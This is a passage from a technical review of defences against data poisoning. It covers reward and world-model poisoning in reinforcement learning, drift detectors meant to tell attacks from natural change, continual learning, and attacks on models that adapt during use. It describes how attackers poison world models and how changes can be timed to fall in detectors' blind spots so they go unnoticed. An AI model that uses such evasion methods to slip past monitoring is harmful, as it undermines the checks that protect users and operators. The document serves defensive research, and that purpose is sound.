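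The attacks in the previous section therefore have an unintended side effect. An attacker who keeps changing the ground or the wind as the victim learns also performs a crude form of domain randomisation, which gives the victim some of the experience it needs to recover. An attacker who computes one altered environment in advance, as Rakhsha and colleagues do, provides no such experience, so this less active attack may be harder to undo.

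For Xu, this is an argument for sharing, because other systems can provide variety that does not depend on the attacker. But an attacker who made the same lasting change to every system would remove that variety too. The Cartpole test is close to this case, but it does not show whether the method can recover without variety. Xu states that the attacker changed the pole length only once and manipulated all ten systems, but not whether the ten poles had different lengths. If they did, sharing supplied the variety. If every pole had a length of 0.5, the method recovered without variety, and the argument needs revising.

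### What the repair depends on

The agent needs clean data from the deployment environment before it has a good policy for that environment. In a grid, 28 moves carry almost no risk. A car with a poisoned policy might crash while collecting its first two episodes, so its designers would need a safe test site that resembled the roads it would use. The diagnosis also describes the environment only as it was during those episodes.

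Clean data may not reveal a backdoor, such as the one that the malicious game partner planted. Ordinary play rarely includes the trigger, so further training on such play is unlikely to change how the agent responds to the trigger. Two clean episodes before deployment would probably not include it either, nor would imagined trajectories based on them.

Xu's recovery stage also assumes the reward function is known. It can correct what an agent learned about friction, but not what it learned from false rewards. Xu suggests that systems could share knowledge about rewards in the same way, but leaves this to future work.

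The server needs several systems whose environments have the same structure, so a designer with only one robot cannot use the method as it stands. Those systems must also send accurate information. In Xu's tests, the poisoned systems accurately reported their altered surroundings. A system under an attacker's control could send false information, which would bring back the problem of hostile sources that Karimireddy and colleagues studied. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile server or participant could corrupt the shared model, and assume that neither exists.

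Xu does not report a test in which nobody attacked any of the systems, so the defence's overhead in that case is unknown. It includes at least running the server and collecting the extra episodes. The Cartpole result suggests that a poor dynamics model could also damage a sound policy.

### When the dynamics model is poisoned

Agents that plan with learned dynamics models, now usually called world models, have become common since Xu's experiments, and researchers have begun to attack the models themselves. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies a model that trains on a million clean transitions and then adapts to 5,000 new ones. The attacker can falsify the recorded outcome of at most 10% of the new transitions, and cannot change the actions, the rewards or the finished model.

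The damage varied widely between tasks. The average score fell from 637 to 478 for a simulated dog learning to run, from 868 to 775 for a walking humanoid, and from 838 to 806 for a running cheetah. The false outcomes were hard to spot because they differed from a clean model's predictions by about as much as real outcomes do. On a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, a detector that accumulated these differences over time scored 0.509, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.864 when the attacker made less effort to hide.

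A defence that discarded the 20% of transitions with the largest prediction errors worsened the results on the humanoid task. Hu and colleagues suspect that it discarded clean data and kept the poisoned data. Filters that discard honest but unusual sources fail in a similar way.

Policy resilience is exposed to the same kind of attack, because its diagnosis stage also adapts a model to new data. Hu and colleagues found that the same number of false transitions did less damage when the model had more new data, though they did not test Xu's method. Xu's agent adapts to at most 28 transitions, so a few false ones would make up a large share of its data.

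The attack has limits. The main experiments assume that the attacker knows the model's design and exact parameters. When Hu and colleagues required the falsified records to form consistent sequences, the attack on the humanoid still worked but was weaker. The poisoned models also made larger prediction errors in use, with the dog's average error rising from 0.052 to 0.064. Someone monitoring those errors might notice, but only after the agent had begun to act on the poisoned model.

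World models can also pass the effects of poisoned data on to other learners. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) shows that robot recordings that look safe to an inspector can cause a world model to generate unsafe training examples. Imagined trajectories therefore can't be trusted just because the world model's input looks clean.

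### Averaging over several environments

A simpler proposal is to train in several environments at once, so that poison in one has less influence. Bouhaddi and Adi (2023), in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who alters rewards. The agent trains in environments drawn at random, where environment i has probability μᵢ, and learns a value Qᵢ(s, a) for each action in each environment. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted average:

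Q(s, a) = μ₁Q₁(s, a) + μ₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose a car practises equally often in three environments, where driving normally is worth 8 and crawling is worth 6. An attacker raises the apparent value of crawling to 9 in one of them. An agent trained only there would crawl, but the averages are 8 for driving normally and 7 for crawling, so the combined agent drives normally. To change its choice, the attacker must raise the apparent value of crawling above 12 in one environment or above 8 in all three. Either way, the total change must exceed 6, compared with 2 for an agent trained in a single environment.

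Averaging harms the agent when the change is real. In the same calculation, if the third environment is slippery and crawling there is truly worth 9, the averages are still 8 and 7, so the agent drives normally on the slippery surface and loses 1 each time. Averaging suppresses an unusual environment whether or not an attacker created it, unless the agent can recognise the environment and learn a separate response. Even without an attack or a change, a single compromise policy may not be the best policy for any particular environment.

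Bouhaddi and Adi add a test for poisoning, although the averaging does not depend on it. The test divides the variance of the observed rewards across environments by the variance expected without an attack, and reports poisoning if the ratio is too high. If the expected rewards are 6, 7 and 8 and the attacker raises the last to 11, the variance rises from 1 to 7. A real improvement in that environment would have the same effect, and adding 3 to all three rewards would not change the variance. Bouhaddi and Adi assume that the attacker cannot poison every reward in every environment. Designers must also know the expected rewards in advance, and if they know them precisely, they could use those instead of the poisoned ones.

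The paper's introduction refers to experimental results, but the paper contains none, and its conclusion leaves experiments to future work. The method's benefits and drawbacks are therefore unmeasured.

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume a more specific attacker, one that changes the rewards as little as possible while making a target policy the best by a set margin. Under that assumption, the learner works out which true rewards could have led to the observed ones, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. If there was no attack, the observed rewards are correct, and this cautious policy can at best match one optimised directly for them.

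Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) prove in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* that a defence that ignores how the attacker works can have regret that grows in proportion to time when the attacker studies the defence and responds. They measure regret against a defender who uses the best setting in hindsight.

### Training a learner on false rewards

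Designers can let a program learn how to handle false rewards instead of writing rules for it. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, do this with an in-context learner, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that reads a record of its recent actions and rewards and chooses the next action. Its parameters stay fixed during use, so it learns about a new task only from the record, and false rewards in the record corrupt what it learns.

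The researchers train the learner on 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. The attackers train to reduce the learner's true reward, with a penalty for exceeding a budget. The learner sees the falsified rewards and trains to name the best action, using correct answers from the researchers' program. Both sides improve together over many rounds.

The main test used bandits with five arms. Each arm's true average reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and the attacker could alter 40% of the rewards over 500 rounds. The table gives the total regret. In the first column of results, each learner faces an attacker trained specifically against it. Thompson sampling is a standard bandit algorithm, and crUCB is one designed to withstand corruption.

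| Learner | Regret against its own attacker | Regret with random alterations | Regret with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learner with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| In-context learner without it | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| crUCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the damage from a purposeful attacker, but it did not help with random alterations. Under those, the adversarially trained learner had the highest regret of the four, though the difference from the untrained version was within the margin of error. Faulty sensors and other accidents may look more like random alterations than like a trained attacker's, so a learner can get better at handling malicious changes without getting better at handling accidental ones.

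Suppose an arm has a true average reward of 0.8 and the attacker subtracts 1.5 from 40% of its rewards. The observed average drops to 0.2, which would mislead an ordinary learner. But the rewards fall into two groups, one around 0.8 and the other around −0.7, and in these tasks no arm has a true average below 0. A learner with experience of such tasks can therefore disregard the lower group. Sasnauskas and colleagues likewise attribute much of their method's advantage to its use of information about which tasks are plausible. They add that the true averages must remain identifiable despite the corruption, so the two-worlds argument still applies to their method.

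The protection also depends on the type of attacker the learner trains against. Regret rose to 88.1 against an attacker that adjusted to the learner's past actions. Training against adjusting attackers reduced it to 37.1, but regret with no attack was then 21.3, compared with 13.8 for the learner trained against simpler attackers.

The loss without an attack can be larger in other tasks. In a small grid with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other, the trained learner earned 242 against its own attacker, while the untrained version earned 144 against its own. With no attack, they earned 267 and 307 respectively. The rule from the first section gives the probability of attack above which the training is worth using. In the bandit task, training improves the result by 35.2 under attack and worsens it by 1.5 otherwise, so the threshold is 1.5/36.7, or about 4%. In the grid, the corresponding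 figures are 98.7 and 39.4, so the threshold is about 29%. Designers without an estimate of p can avoid labelling individual changes, but they still need a rough idea of how common attacks are to decide whether to use the defence.

The method needs clean training tasks and a source of correct actions. When the researchers replaced 30% of the correct actions in the bandit task with second-best ones, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. They did not test tasks in which the true rewards change partway through. If a real change made an arm with an average reward of 0.8 give about −0.7 in 40% of rounds, its true average would fall to 0.2. A learner that had learned to ignore such low rewards could keep choosing that arm as if its average were still 0.8.

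## Experiments with detectors that separate attacks from natural change

The defences in the previous section do not determine whether a change was an attack. A detector is meant to do this first, so that the learner can adapt to a natural change and reject a malicious one. Researchers built the detectors below for programs that classify items such as web pages or photographs, not for agents that act in an environment.

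A classifier often learns from a continuous stream of data. Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that generates the stream, as when shoppers' tastes change or a sensor fails. A standard drift detector compares the classifier's error rate, or some statistic of the data, with two thresholds. When the monitored value passes the first, the system starts saving recent examples and training a new classifier on them in the background. When it passes the second, the new classifier replaces the old one. An attacker who can insert false examples may therefore cause the system to replace a good classifier with one trained on the attacker's data.

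### Filtering the data before looking for drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, divide poisoning attacks into two types. In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts unrelated false examples, such as ordinary data with the wrong labels. These do not set off a drift alarm, but they can slow or exaggerate the classifier's response to a real change. In a concept-based attack, the false examples are consistent with each other and look like data from a new situation. They can cause a false alarm, or contradict a real change so thoroughly that the classifier fails to adapt to it.

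To separate attacks from real drift, Korycki and Krawczyk assume that a real change makes up a growing share of the stream, while attacks come and go and account for a small share of the data. A saboteur who keeps up an attack long enough breaks this assumption.

Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. One layer holds an example's features, another holds its label, and a hidden layer between them stores a compressed version of both. The network assigns every combination of values a number called its energy, and the lower the energy, the more probable the combination. Training lowers the energy of combinations that resemble the data. The detector then works as follows:

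1. It passes each new example through the hidden layer and reconstructs the features and the label.
2. It measures the distance between the original and the reconstruction, and averages this error over a batch of 25 to 100 examples.
3. It fits a straight line to the recent averages to find their trend.
4. It tests whether the trend in one batch helps to predict the trend in the next. If not, it signals drift.

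A plain network of this kind would gradually learn to reproduce poisoned data too. Korycki and Krawczyk therefore add two filters. The first limits how far extreme examples can move the network's weights. The second models noise and has a switch for each feature. When a value fits the noise model better than it fits the clean data, the switch turns that feature off, so it has little effect on training.

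The experiments tested the detector on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million examples, half of them artificial and half from sources such as particle physics and network security. Instance-based attacks gave 5% to 25% of the examples a random wrong label. Concept-based attacks inserted between 10 and 100 artificial clusters of 250 examples each. With five standard detectors, the classifier's accuracy approached random guessing in many streams as the share of wrong labels grew, and the clusters eventually pushed it below random guessing. With the new detector, accuracy did not fall sharply in any stream, even with 25% of the labels wrong.

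The paper summarises such results with a measure called Relative Loss of Robustness. If M₀ is the accuracy on clean data and M is the accuracy under attack, the measure is

(M₀ − M) / M₀

averaged over the different strengths of attack. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a loss of 0.25, so lower values should be better. However, the paper ranks the detector with the highest values as the best. Its own detector scores between 0.60 and 0.95, and comes first on all 12 streams under both types of attack. These values would make sense as the share of accuracy that survives an attack, which would also match the accuracy results, but the paper does not define them that way. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the differences.

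If higher values are indeed better, the two filters do different jobs. These are the scores on an artificial stream in which the correct boundary between two categories slowly moves, averaged over tests in which the detector saw all the labels or only some of them:

| Version of the detector | Wrong labels | False clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No filters | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Limit on extreme examples only | 0.77 | 0.44 |
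| Noise model only | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Both filters | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The tests provide less evidence about malice than the paper's title suggests. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish attacks from noise by the attacker's intent and careful design, but their simulated attacks include random wrong labels, which a careless annotator could also produce. The largest set of false clusters contained 25,000 examples, at most 2.5% of any stream, so the attacks fitted the assumption that attacks are small. None of the simulated attackers adapted to the detector. Korycki and Krawczyk also measured the classifier's accuracy rather than how often the detector mistook a short-lived real event for an attack.

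### Drift as a reaction to the classifier

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe an attacker who sends inputs to a deployed classifier, studies its outputs, and then designs malicious inputs that pass as legitimate. The resulting drift affects only the malicious inputs, and its form depends on the classifier under attack. Designers can therefore partly control what an attack will look like by choosing the classifier.

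Suppose a classifier of web pages uses two features, and both equal 1 on legitimate pages and 0 on malicious ones. If the classifier checks both, an attacker can learn by trial and error to set both to 1. No detector that uses only those features can then tell the malicious page from a legitimate one. If the classifier checks only the first feature, the attacker learns to change that one but learns nothing about the second. A second classifier that checks the other feature, and whose outputs are kept private, would still reject many of the attacker's pages.

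Sethi and Kantardzic turn this into a method with a public model and a hidden one. They rank the features by usefulness and assign them alternately to the two models, so that each can classify well alone. They use the original training data to estimate how often the models normally disagree and how much that rate varies. In use, the system keeps a running average of the disagreement rate and flags a possible attack when the average moves more than three standard deviations from normal. If the models normally disagree on 4% of inputs, with a standard deviation of 1%, the system flags a rate above 7% or below 1%. An expert then labels 500 examples. If accuracy has also fallen by more than three standard deviations, the system treats the attack as confirmed and retrains both models on the labelled examples.

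The researchers built a stream of 20,000 examples from each of four data sets, which included phishing pages and the mouse movements of people and bots. An attack began halfway through each stream.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of examples labelled | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 68.9–74.3% | None | 0 of 4 |
| Monitor how many inputs the classifier is unsure about | 68.5–74.2% | None | 0 of 4 |
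| Hidden model, same division of features after an attack | 85.4–97.4% | 2.5–5% | 4 of 4 |
| Hidden model, new division of features after an attack | 91.3–96.5% | 2.5% | 4 of 4 |
| Label everything and monitor accuracy | 93.8–97.7% | 100% | 4 of 4 |

The second method failed because the simulated attacker discarded any input that seemed likely to fall in the uncertain region. Dividing the features again after an attack gave higher accuracy on three of the four data sets, but it also moves hidden features into the public model. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that an attacker could collect information about these features over several rounds, and advise designers to keep the old division as long as it works.

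Once the system has confirmed an attack, it adapts to it, which is the opposite of the response in most poisoning research. This is right because the classifier will keep receiving the attacker's inputs in deployment and the expert has labelled them correctly. The expert's labels show that accuracy has fallen, but not why. If legitimate websites adopted a new design, the models might also disagree more and make more mistakes, and the system would record an attack that never happened. The error would do little harm, because retraining is also the right response to a new design. The experiments do not test this case, because the legitimate inputs in the streams never change.

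### Undoing a suspicious task

A learner trained on poisoned data needs to avoid adapting to the poison or be able to reverse the damage. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) study image classifiers that learn a sequence of tasks, each adding new categories, without storing old examples. The attacker controls the data for one task and has no access to the model or any other task.

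Even this weak attacker did considerable damage with ordinary image distortions and correct labels. In one experiment, a network learned 100 categories of small photographs over six tasks. Blurring every picture in one of the later tasks reduced the final accuracy over all categories from 48.8% to 39.1%. Blurring only half the categories in that task reduced it to 39.9% but did more harm to the tasks that followed. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that the network learned to tell the categories apart by the blur, which made the real differences harder to learn in later tasks.

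A designer who checked the network's accuracy on the new task would have had little warning, because the test pictures normally come from the same source as the training pictures and so are also blurred. Making the network resist change more strongly reduced the damage to later tasks but increased the damage to earlier ones.

The proposed defence checks each task after the network has learned it:

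1. Save the network's weights before the task.
2. Train the network on the task.
3. Run the task's pictures through the old and new versions of the network. For each layer, measure how far the average response has moved.
4. Add up these distances from the first layer to the last, and measure how steeply the running total rises, as an angle.
5. If the angle exceeds a threshold, restore the saved weights and skip the task.

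The designers set the threshold using one early task that they know to be clean. They train on it several times from different random starting points and use the resulting range of normal angles to choose the threshold. The table shows the results for four thresholds. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the angles.

| Cut-off | Caught when all categories were blurred | Caught when half were blurred | Clean tasks wrongly flagged |
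|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clean angle | 80% | 60% | 2% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2% |
| Highest angle minus the interquartile range | 95% | 70% | 9% |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20% |

The attack that blurred half the categories was harder to catch at every cut-off because it altered less of the task. But attackers cannot reduce the poison much further, because blurring only 80% of the pictures in those categories did far less damage.

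Stored clean examples protected the learner, as they did in Hu and Duan's experiments. With 2,000 of them, poisoning one task barely affected accuracy on the others. Pawlak and colleagues call this protection unrealistic because they poisoned only one task.

### How often an alarm is right

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are. Pawlak and colleagues argue that clean tasks should be much more common than poisoned ones in practice, and describe a test set with 8% poisoned tasks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned tasks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In 1,000 tasks at that 8% rate, it would flag 72 of the 80 poisoned tasks and 92 of the 920 clean ones, so only 72 of its 164 alarms, or about 44%, would be correct. If 2% of tasks were poisoned, about 16% of alarms would be correct.

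The same effect makes the published results look better than they would be at the stated rate of 8% poisoned tasks. The overall accuracies that Pawlak and colleagues report fit a set of 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones (31% poisoned), not a set with 8% poisoned. In the 31% set, the third cut-off in the table flags 19 fully blurred tasks and 4 clean ones, so 83% of its alarms are correct. With 8% poisoned tasks and the same error rates, about 48% would be correct.

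A detector that is usually wrong when it raises an alarm can still be worth following. The first section used a loss of 90 for adapting to an attack and 10 for ignoring a useful change. With those losses, the detector in the 90% and 10% example gives these totals over 1,000 tasks:

| Share of tasks poisoned | Adapt to every task | Skip every task | Skip only the flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7,200 | 9,200 | 1,640 |
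| 2% | 1,800 | 9,800 | 1,160 |
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 1,080 |

In the last row, the learner loses more by skipping the useful tasks that the detector flags than it saves by avoiding attacks. With these losses and error rates, the detector is worth following only if more than about 1.2% of tasks are poisoned. That threshold would rise if attackers learned to avoid detection, because the 90% detection rate is an average over the attacks in a test, and an attacker can choose the ones the detector tends to miss.

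### Comparing two consecutive tasks

A detector that relies on how far a task moves the model can flag a clean task after missing an attack, because the clean task may move the model a long way as it corrects the damage. Hu and Duan, whose impossibility theorem appeared earlier, designed a detector for infrequent attacks that avoids this problem by combining two consecutive updates.

A friction estimate shows how it works. Suppose each new estimate is halfway between the old estimate and the new reading, and the true value is 0.7. In this simple case, the detector's score is the size of

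2 × (latest update) − (previous update)

| Situation | Readings | Estimates | Updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from an earlier attack | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.5 → 0.6 | +0.2, +0.1 | 0 |
| New attack | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 → 0.7 → 0.5 | 0, −0.2 | 0.4 |

Both rows include an update of size 0.2, so update size cannot separate them. The score separates them because it always equals the gap between the two readings, whatever the earlier estimate was. The full method does the same for models with many parameters, using matrices to cancel the effect of the earlier model and to compare the two tasks only on the features they share.

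The detector raises an alarm when the score is several times higher than the average of recent scores. A high score does not identify which of the two tasks was poisoned, so the learner undoes both updates. It therefore usually loses the update from a clean task as well when an attack is isolated. The method requires most of the recent tasks to be clean, since the average would otherwise already include scores from attacks, but it does not require a task that the designers have certified as clean.

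In Hu and Duan's experiments with 10 poisoned tasks out of 100, the detector caught all ten attacks on both photo datasets. On the dataset where the network started with pretrained features, its accuracy was similar to an unattacked learner's. Test accuracy alone did not clearly reveal the attacks on that dataset, but the detection score peaked sharply at each one.

They also derive a threshold that controls false alarms. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, no pair of clean tasks will exceed it at any point in training. However, the proof assumes that all clean tasks have the same correct answer and differ only through noise, so the guarantee does not cover false alarms from natural change. The threshold for arbitrary noise also rises with the number of tasks, and is ten times as high for 10,000 tasks as for 100, all else being equal.

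In the friction example, suppose the road really does become icy and every reading from then on is 0.3. The first icy task raises an alarm, and the learner discards it. The learner then has no recent pair of updates to compare, so it accepts the second icy task unchecked. The third matches the second and raises no alarm, and from then on the learner adapts to ice. It would respond the same way to a saboteur who kept the readings at 0.3. The method works well as long as attacks are brief, because it rejects brief changes and accepts lasting ones.

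### Changes that get past a detector

The attackers in the tests so far did not know about the detector, except for those who avoided uncertain inputs. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) works out mathematically which changes a detector will miss. Many detectors compare two windows of data, such as the latest 100 observations and the 100 before them. If the road alternates between 50 dry observations and 50 icy ones, every window of 100 contains 50 of each. The two windows always have the same overall distribution, so the detector misses the changes.

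Hinder and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a detector of this kind misses a change exactly when the change repeats with a period equal to the window length. Other detectors compare the latest data with a fixed sample from the start of the stream. These miss a repeating change if its average also matches that sample. In tests on artificial data, the theory correctly predicted which detectors would miss which changes, with one exception. Combining detectors helps because a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. For example, a detector with a starting sample of 100 missed one repeating pattern that a detector with a starting sample of 150 easily detected.

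A detector's blind spot can be useful if it makes the detector ignore benign changes. Hinder and colleagues applied their theory to a water network, where engineers want to detect leaks from changes in pressure. Demand for water rises and falls every day and differs at weekends. A detector with one-day windows raised alarms at weekends, while one with one-week windows ignored the weekly pattern and mainly detected the leak. This is a simple way to separate an expected benign change from an unexpected change, and designers need to know only how often the benign pattern repeats. However, the detector would also miss sabotage that followed the same weekly pattern.

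In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot study attackers who try to fool a malware classifier and a drift detector together. They consider a company whose classifier labels programs as malicious or benign. Because malware keeps evolving, a drift detector also picks out the most unusual programs, usually 500 of them, for human analysts to inspect. In one of the two data sets, 500 programs is about 8% of the new ones. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware as benign and the detector leaves it off the analysts' list.

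The attackers knew 10% of the company's training data and practised on models of their own. Their success rate against the classifier alone rose from 78% to 100% as the permitted size of modifications to the malware rose from 0.25 to 1 on the paper's scale. When the classifier was combined with a detector called CADE, success began to fall once the modifications became large. CADE measures how far a program lies from typical examples of each class, and a heavily modified program no longer resembled benign software or anything else in the training data.

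A second detector, Transcendent, uses a program's distance from the boundary between malicious and benign programs. A program can differ greatly from typical benign software and still be far on the benign side of that boundary, so Transcendent did not flag some heavily modified malware that CADE would flag. An attacker who knows which detector a company uses can therefore choose an attack that it is more likely to miss.

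Yang and colleagues also tested poisoning. The attackers submitted correctly labelled benign programs that shared a modification, so that the retrained classifier would associate the modification with benign software. Adding more of these programs sometimes made the attack less successful. CADE's network has to reconstruct each program accurately from a compressed version, so it must keep the compressed versions apart. There was not enough room for so many modified programs near the typical benign examples, so the network moved them further out, where they looked more unusual. The drift detector therefore limits how strong an attack can be, much as the need for stealth limits an attacker who alters the ground or the wind.

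### Malice, harm and unfamiliarity

Each of these detectors responds to something that often accompanies an attack, rather than to intent itself, so innocent changes can also trigger it. The examples in the table follow from how each method works, and the experiments did not test most of them.

| Detector | Trusted information it needs | Innocent change it may reject or misclassify | Attack it may miss |
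|---|---|---|---|
| Korycki and Krawczyk | A mostly clean stream and some correct labels | A brief real event | A long, consistent attack |
| Sethi and Kantardzic | Clean training data, an honest expert and a secret model | A new design for legitimate websites | An exact copy of a legitimate input |
| Pawlak and colleagues | One clean task near the start | A new camera that takes blurred pictures | A mild distortion |
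| Hu and Duan | Mostly clean recent tasks | A sudden change in the weather | A steady shift |

Pawlak and colleagues' detector comes closer to measuring harm than malice. They note that the mildest distortions do almost no damage, and compare them to the small changes that designers deliberately make to training pictures. Missing these distortions therefore does little harm. But the detector would reject pictures from a new camera with a poor lens, even if the deployed system were going to use that camera.

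Sethi and Kantardzic's method is the most plausible way to recognise an attacker, because it looks for a trace of how the attacker works. An attacker who learns by probing the public model will copy the features it uses but get many of the hidden features wrong. There is no particular reason for natural drift to affect the two sets so differently, although it sometimes will. The method fails if the attacker can learn about the hidden features in another way, such as by copying legitimate web pages in full.

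In the malware study, the detector selects programs for analysts to examine, and the analysts decide whether each one is malicious. This suits a detector with many false alarms, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time but does not deprive the learner of useful data. It also requires enough analysts, and an attacker could use up their time by flooding the system with harmless but unusual programs.

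These experiments do not show how well the detectors would work in reinforcement learning, where Xu wanted the learner to make the same choice between resisting and adapting. A reinforcement learning agent's actions affect what it sees next, whereas the classifiers in these tests do not choose their examples. As the car in the earlier example learns to brake sooner, it skids less often, and a detector that monitored skids might mistake this improvement for a less slippery road. A detector for such an agent would have to compare what follows the same action in the same state, such as braking hard at 50 kilometres an hour, before and after the suspected change. Unlike a classifier, the agent can carry out that test whenever it needs to, as long as it has a road that the saboteur cannot reach.

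## Experiments on models that keep adapting during use

In test-time adaptation, a model keeps updating itself after deployment, using the inputs users send it. These inputs come without correct answers, so the model learns from patterns in them and from its own predictions. The inputs become part of the model's training environment, so anyone who can submit one can change that environment. Most of the experiments below use image classifiers that process pictures from many users together, in batches of about 200.

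### How one input affects the others

Adaptation can help a great deal when conditions change naturally. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) reports on a classifier of small photographs that was 93.0% accurate on undamaged pictures, 64.8% in simulated fog and 19.2% at very low contrast. After it adapted to similar pictures with a method called TENT, its accuracy rose to 85.4% in fog and 84.3% at low contrast.

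Most of these methods rely on normalisation, a step that many image classifiers perform in each layer to keep their internal values in a familiar range:

normalised value = scale × (value − mean) / spread + offset

An ordinary classifier normalises the values inside its network using a mean and spread (standard deviation) fixed during training. Suppose one value averaged 5 on clear training pictures, with a spread of 2. A picture with a value of 7 then normalises to 1, ignoring the scale and offset. If fog adds 4 to every value, the same scene gives 11, which normalises to 3 and causes errors in the later layers. An adapting classifier recomputes the mean from the foggy batch as 9, so 11 normalises to 1 again.

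The recomputed mean also makes each prediction depend on other people's pictures. If nine pictures give a value of 1 and a tenth gives 101, the mean is 11. The classifier subtracts 11 from all ten values, so one user's picture can change the predictions for everyone else's.

TENT gives an attacker a second way to influence the model. After each batch, it adjusts the scale and offset to make the model's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0.69 when the model is split evenly between two categories and 0.33 when it is split 90% to 10%. Without labels, TENT cannot check whether the model is growing more confident in right answers or wrong ones, and a drift detector cannot calculate an error rate to monitor. The adjustments also carry over, so a hostile picture can affect predictions in later batches.

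### The first attacks

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker who knew the model's current parameters and could see every other picture in the batch, as a malicious insider might. On ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with simulated weather, blur and noise, the attacker put 10 malicious pictures in a batch of 200. The model then gave the attacker's chosen label to another user's unaltered picture in at least 92.8% of trials with each of the six adaptation methods tested. In a separate test, 20 malicious pictures raised the error rate on other users' pictures from 47.8% to 79.0%.

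The hostile pictures could also look like part of the natural change. In batches of pictures with simulated snow, Wu and colleagues hid the attack in the pattern of the snowflakes. When 20 of the 200 pictures were hostile, the attack succeeded in 64% to 68% of trials.

The attacker in Cong and colleagues' experiments had much less access. It knew which adaptation method the model used and had pictures similar to the training data, but it could not see the model's parameters or other users' inputs. In the most striking result, 10 pictures from the attacker cut accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. These were ordinary pictures with random noise added, so a faulty camera might do similar harm.

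In that test, however, the hostile pictures arrived in an unbroken sequence. When about a fifth of the batches were hostile and the rest were ordinary, mixed together, a classifier using TENT lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on undamaged pictures and 11.6 on low-contrast ones.

The models could also recover. Cong and colleagues sent one of them 500 hostile pictures followed by 500 ordinary blurred ones, and its accuracy on blurred pictures returned to 66.2%, about what it was after a much smaller attack. When the order was reversed, accuracy ended at 44.4%. Continued adaptation therefore provides some resilience, but people who use the model before it recovers still get wrong answers. Of four defences in the study, only training on hostile examples in advance prevented the damage, but it lowered ordinary accuracy and made each round of training about 13 times as long.

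### Attackers with realistic access

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that such tests can exaggerate the danger. The attacker they consider knows the model's design and initial parameters, which is plausible because many services start from a published model. It cannot see how the parameters change after deployment, only its own inputs and the model's replies. It also has to send its pictures while other people are using the service.

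Two of their assumptions still favour the attacker. Half of all inputs are hostile, which would be hard to arrange on a busy service. The attacker may also change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, which someone looking at the pictures might notice.

Su and colleagues adapted the two 2023 attacks to these rules and added two stronger ones of their own. The table gives error rates on other users' pictures from CIFAR-10-C, a set of small, damaged photographs. Without adaptation, the error rate was 43.8%.

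| Adaptation method | No attack | Worse of the two 2023 attacks | Worse of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

Realistic access greatly weakened the older attacks. With full access and 20% hostile pictures, Wu and colleagues had raised TENT's error rate on CIFAR-10-C by 16.5 points. With realistic access, the same attack raised it by 6.3 points, even with 50% hostile pictures. The comparison is rough because the studies used different networks and damaged the pictures to different degrees. Averaged over seven adaptation methods, one older attack raised the error rate from 18.3% to 20.1%, and the other raised it to 21.7%.

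The choice of adaptation method mattered more than the choice of attack. Under the strongest attack, TENT did far worse than a model that never adapted. By the rule from the first section, TENT is worth using here only if the probability of an attack is below about 44%. CoTTA and ROID did much better than the unadapted model even under attack, so a designer who used either would not need to estimate that probability. On ImageNet-C, all four methods tested beat the unadapted model under every attack.

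CoTTA and ROID do not try to identify hostile inputs. CoTTA relies on a slowly changing average of the model's parameters, and ROID keeps mixing the original parameters back in. Both let the model follow a lasting change while limiting what a short burst of inputs can do. In a separate test, Su and colleagues added protections to TENT's basic method one at a time:

- Ignoring pictures that the model was unsure about cut the error rate under the strongest attack from 73.9% to 35.9%.
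- Also requiring consistent predictions for altered copies of each picture cut it to 20.1%.
- Adding a slowly changing average brought it to 19.8%.

Such protections need not reduce the benefit of adaptation, since CoTTA and ROID also made fewer errors than TENT when nobody attacked.

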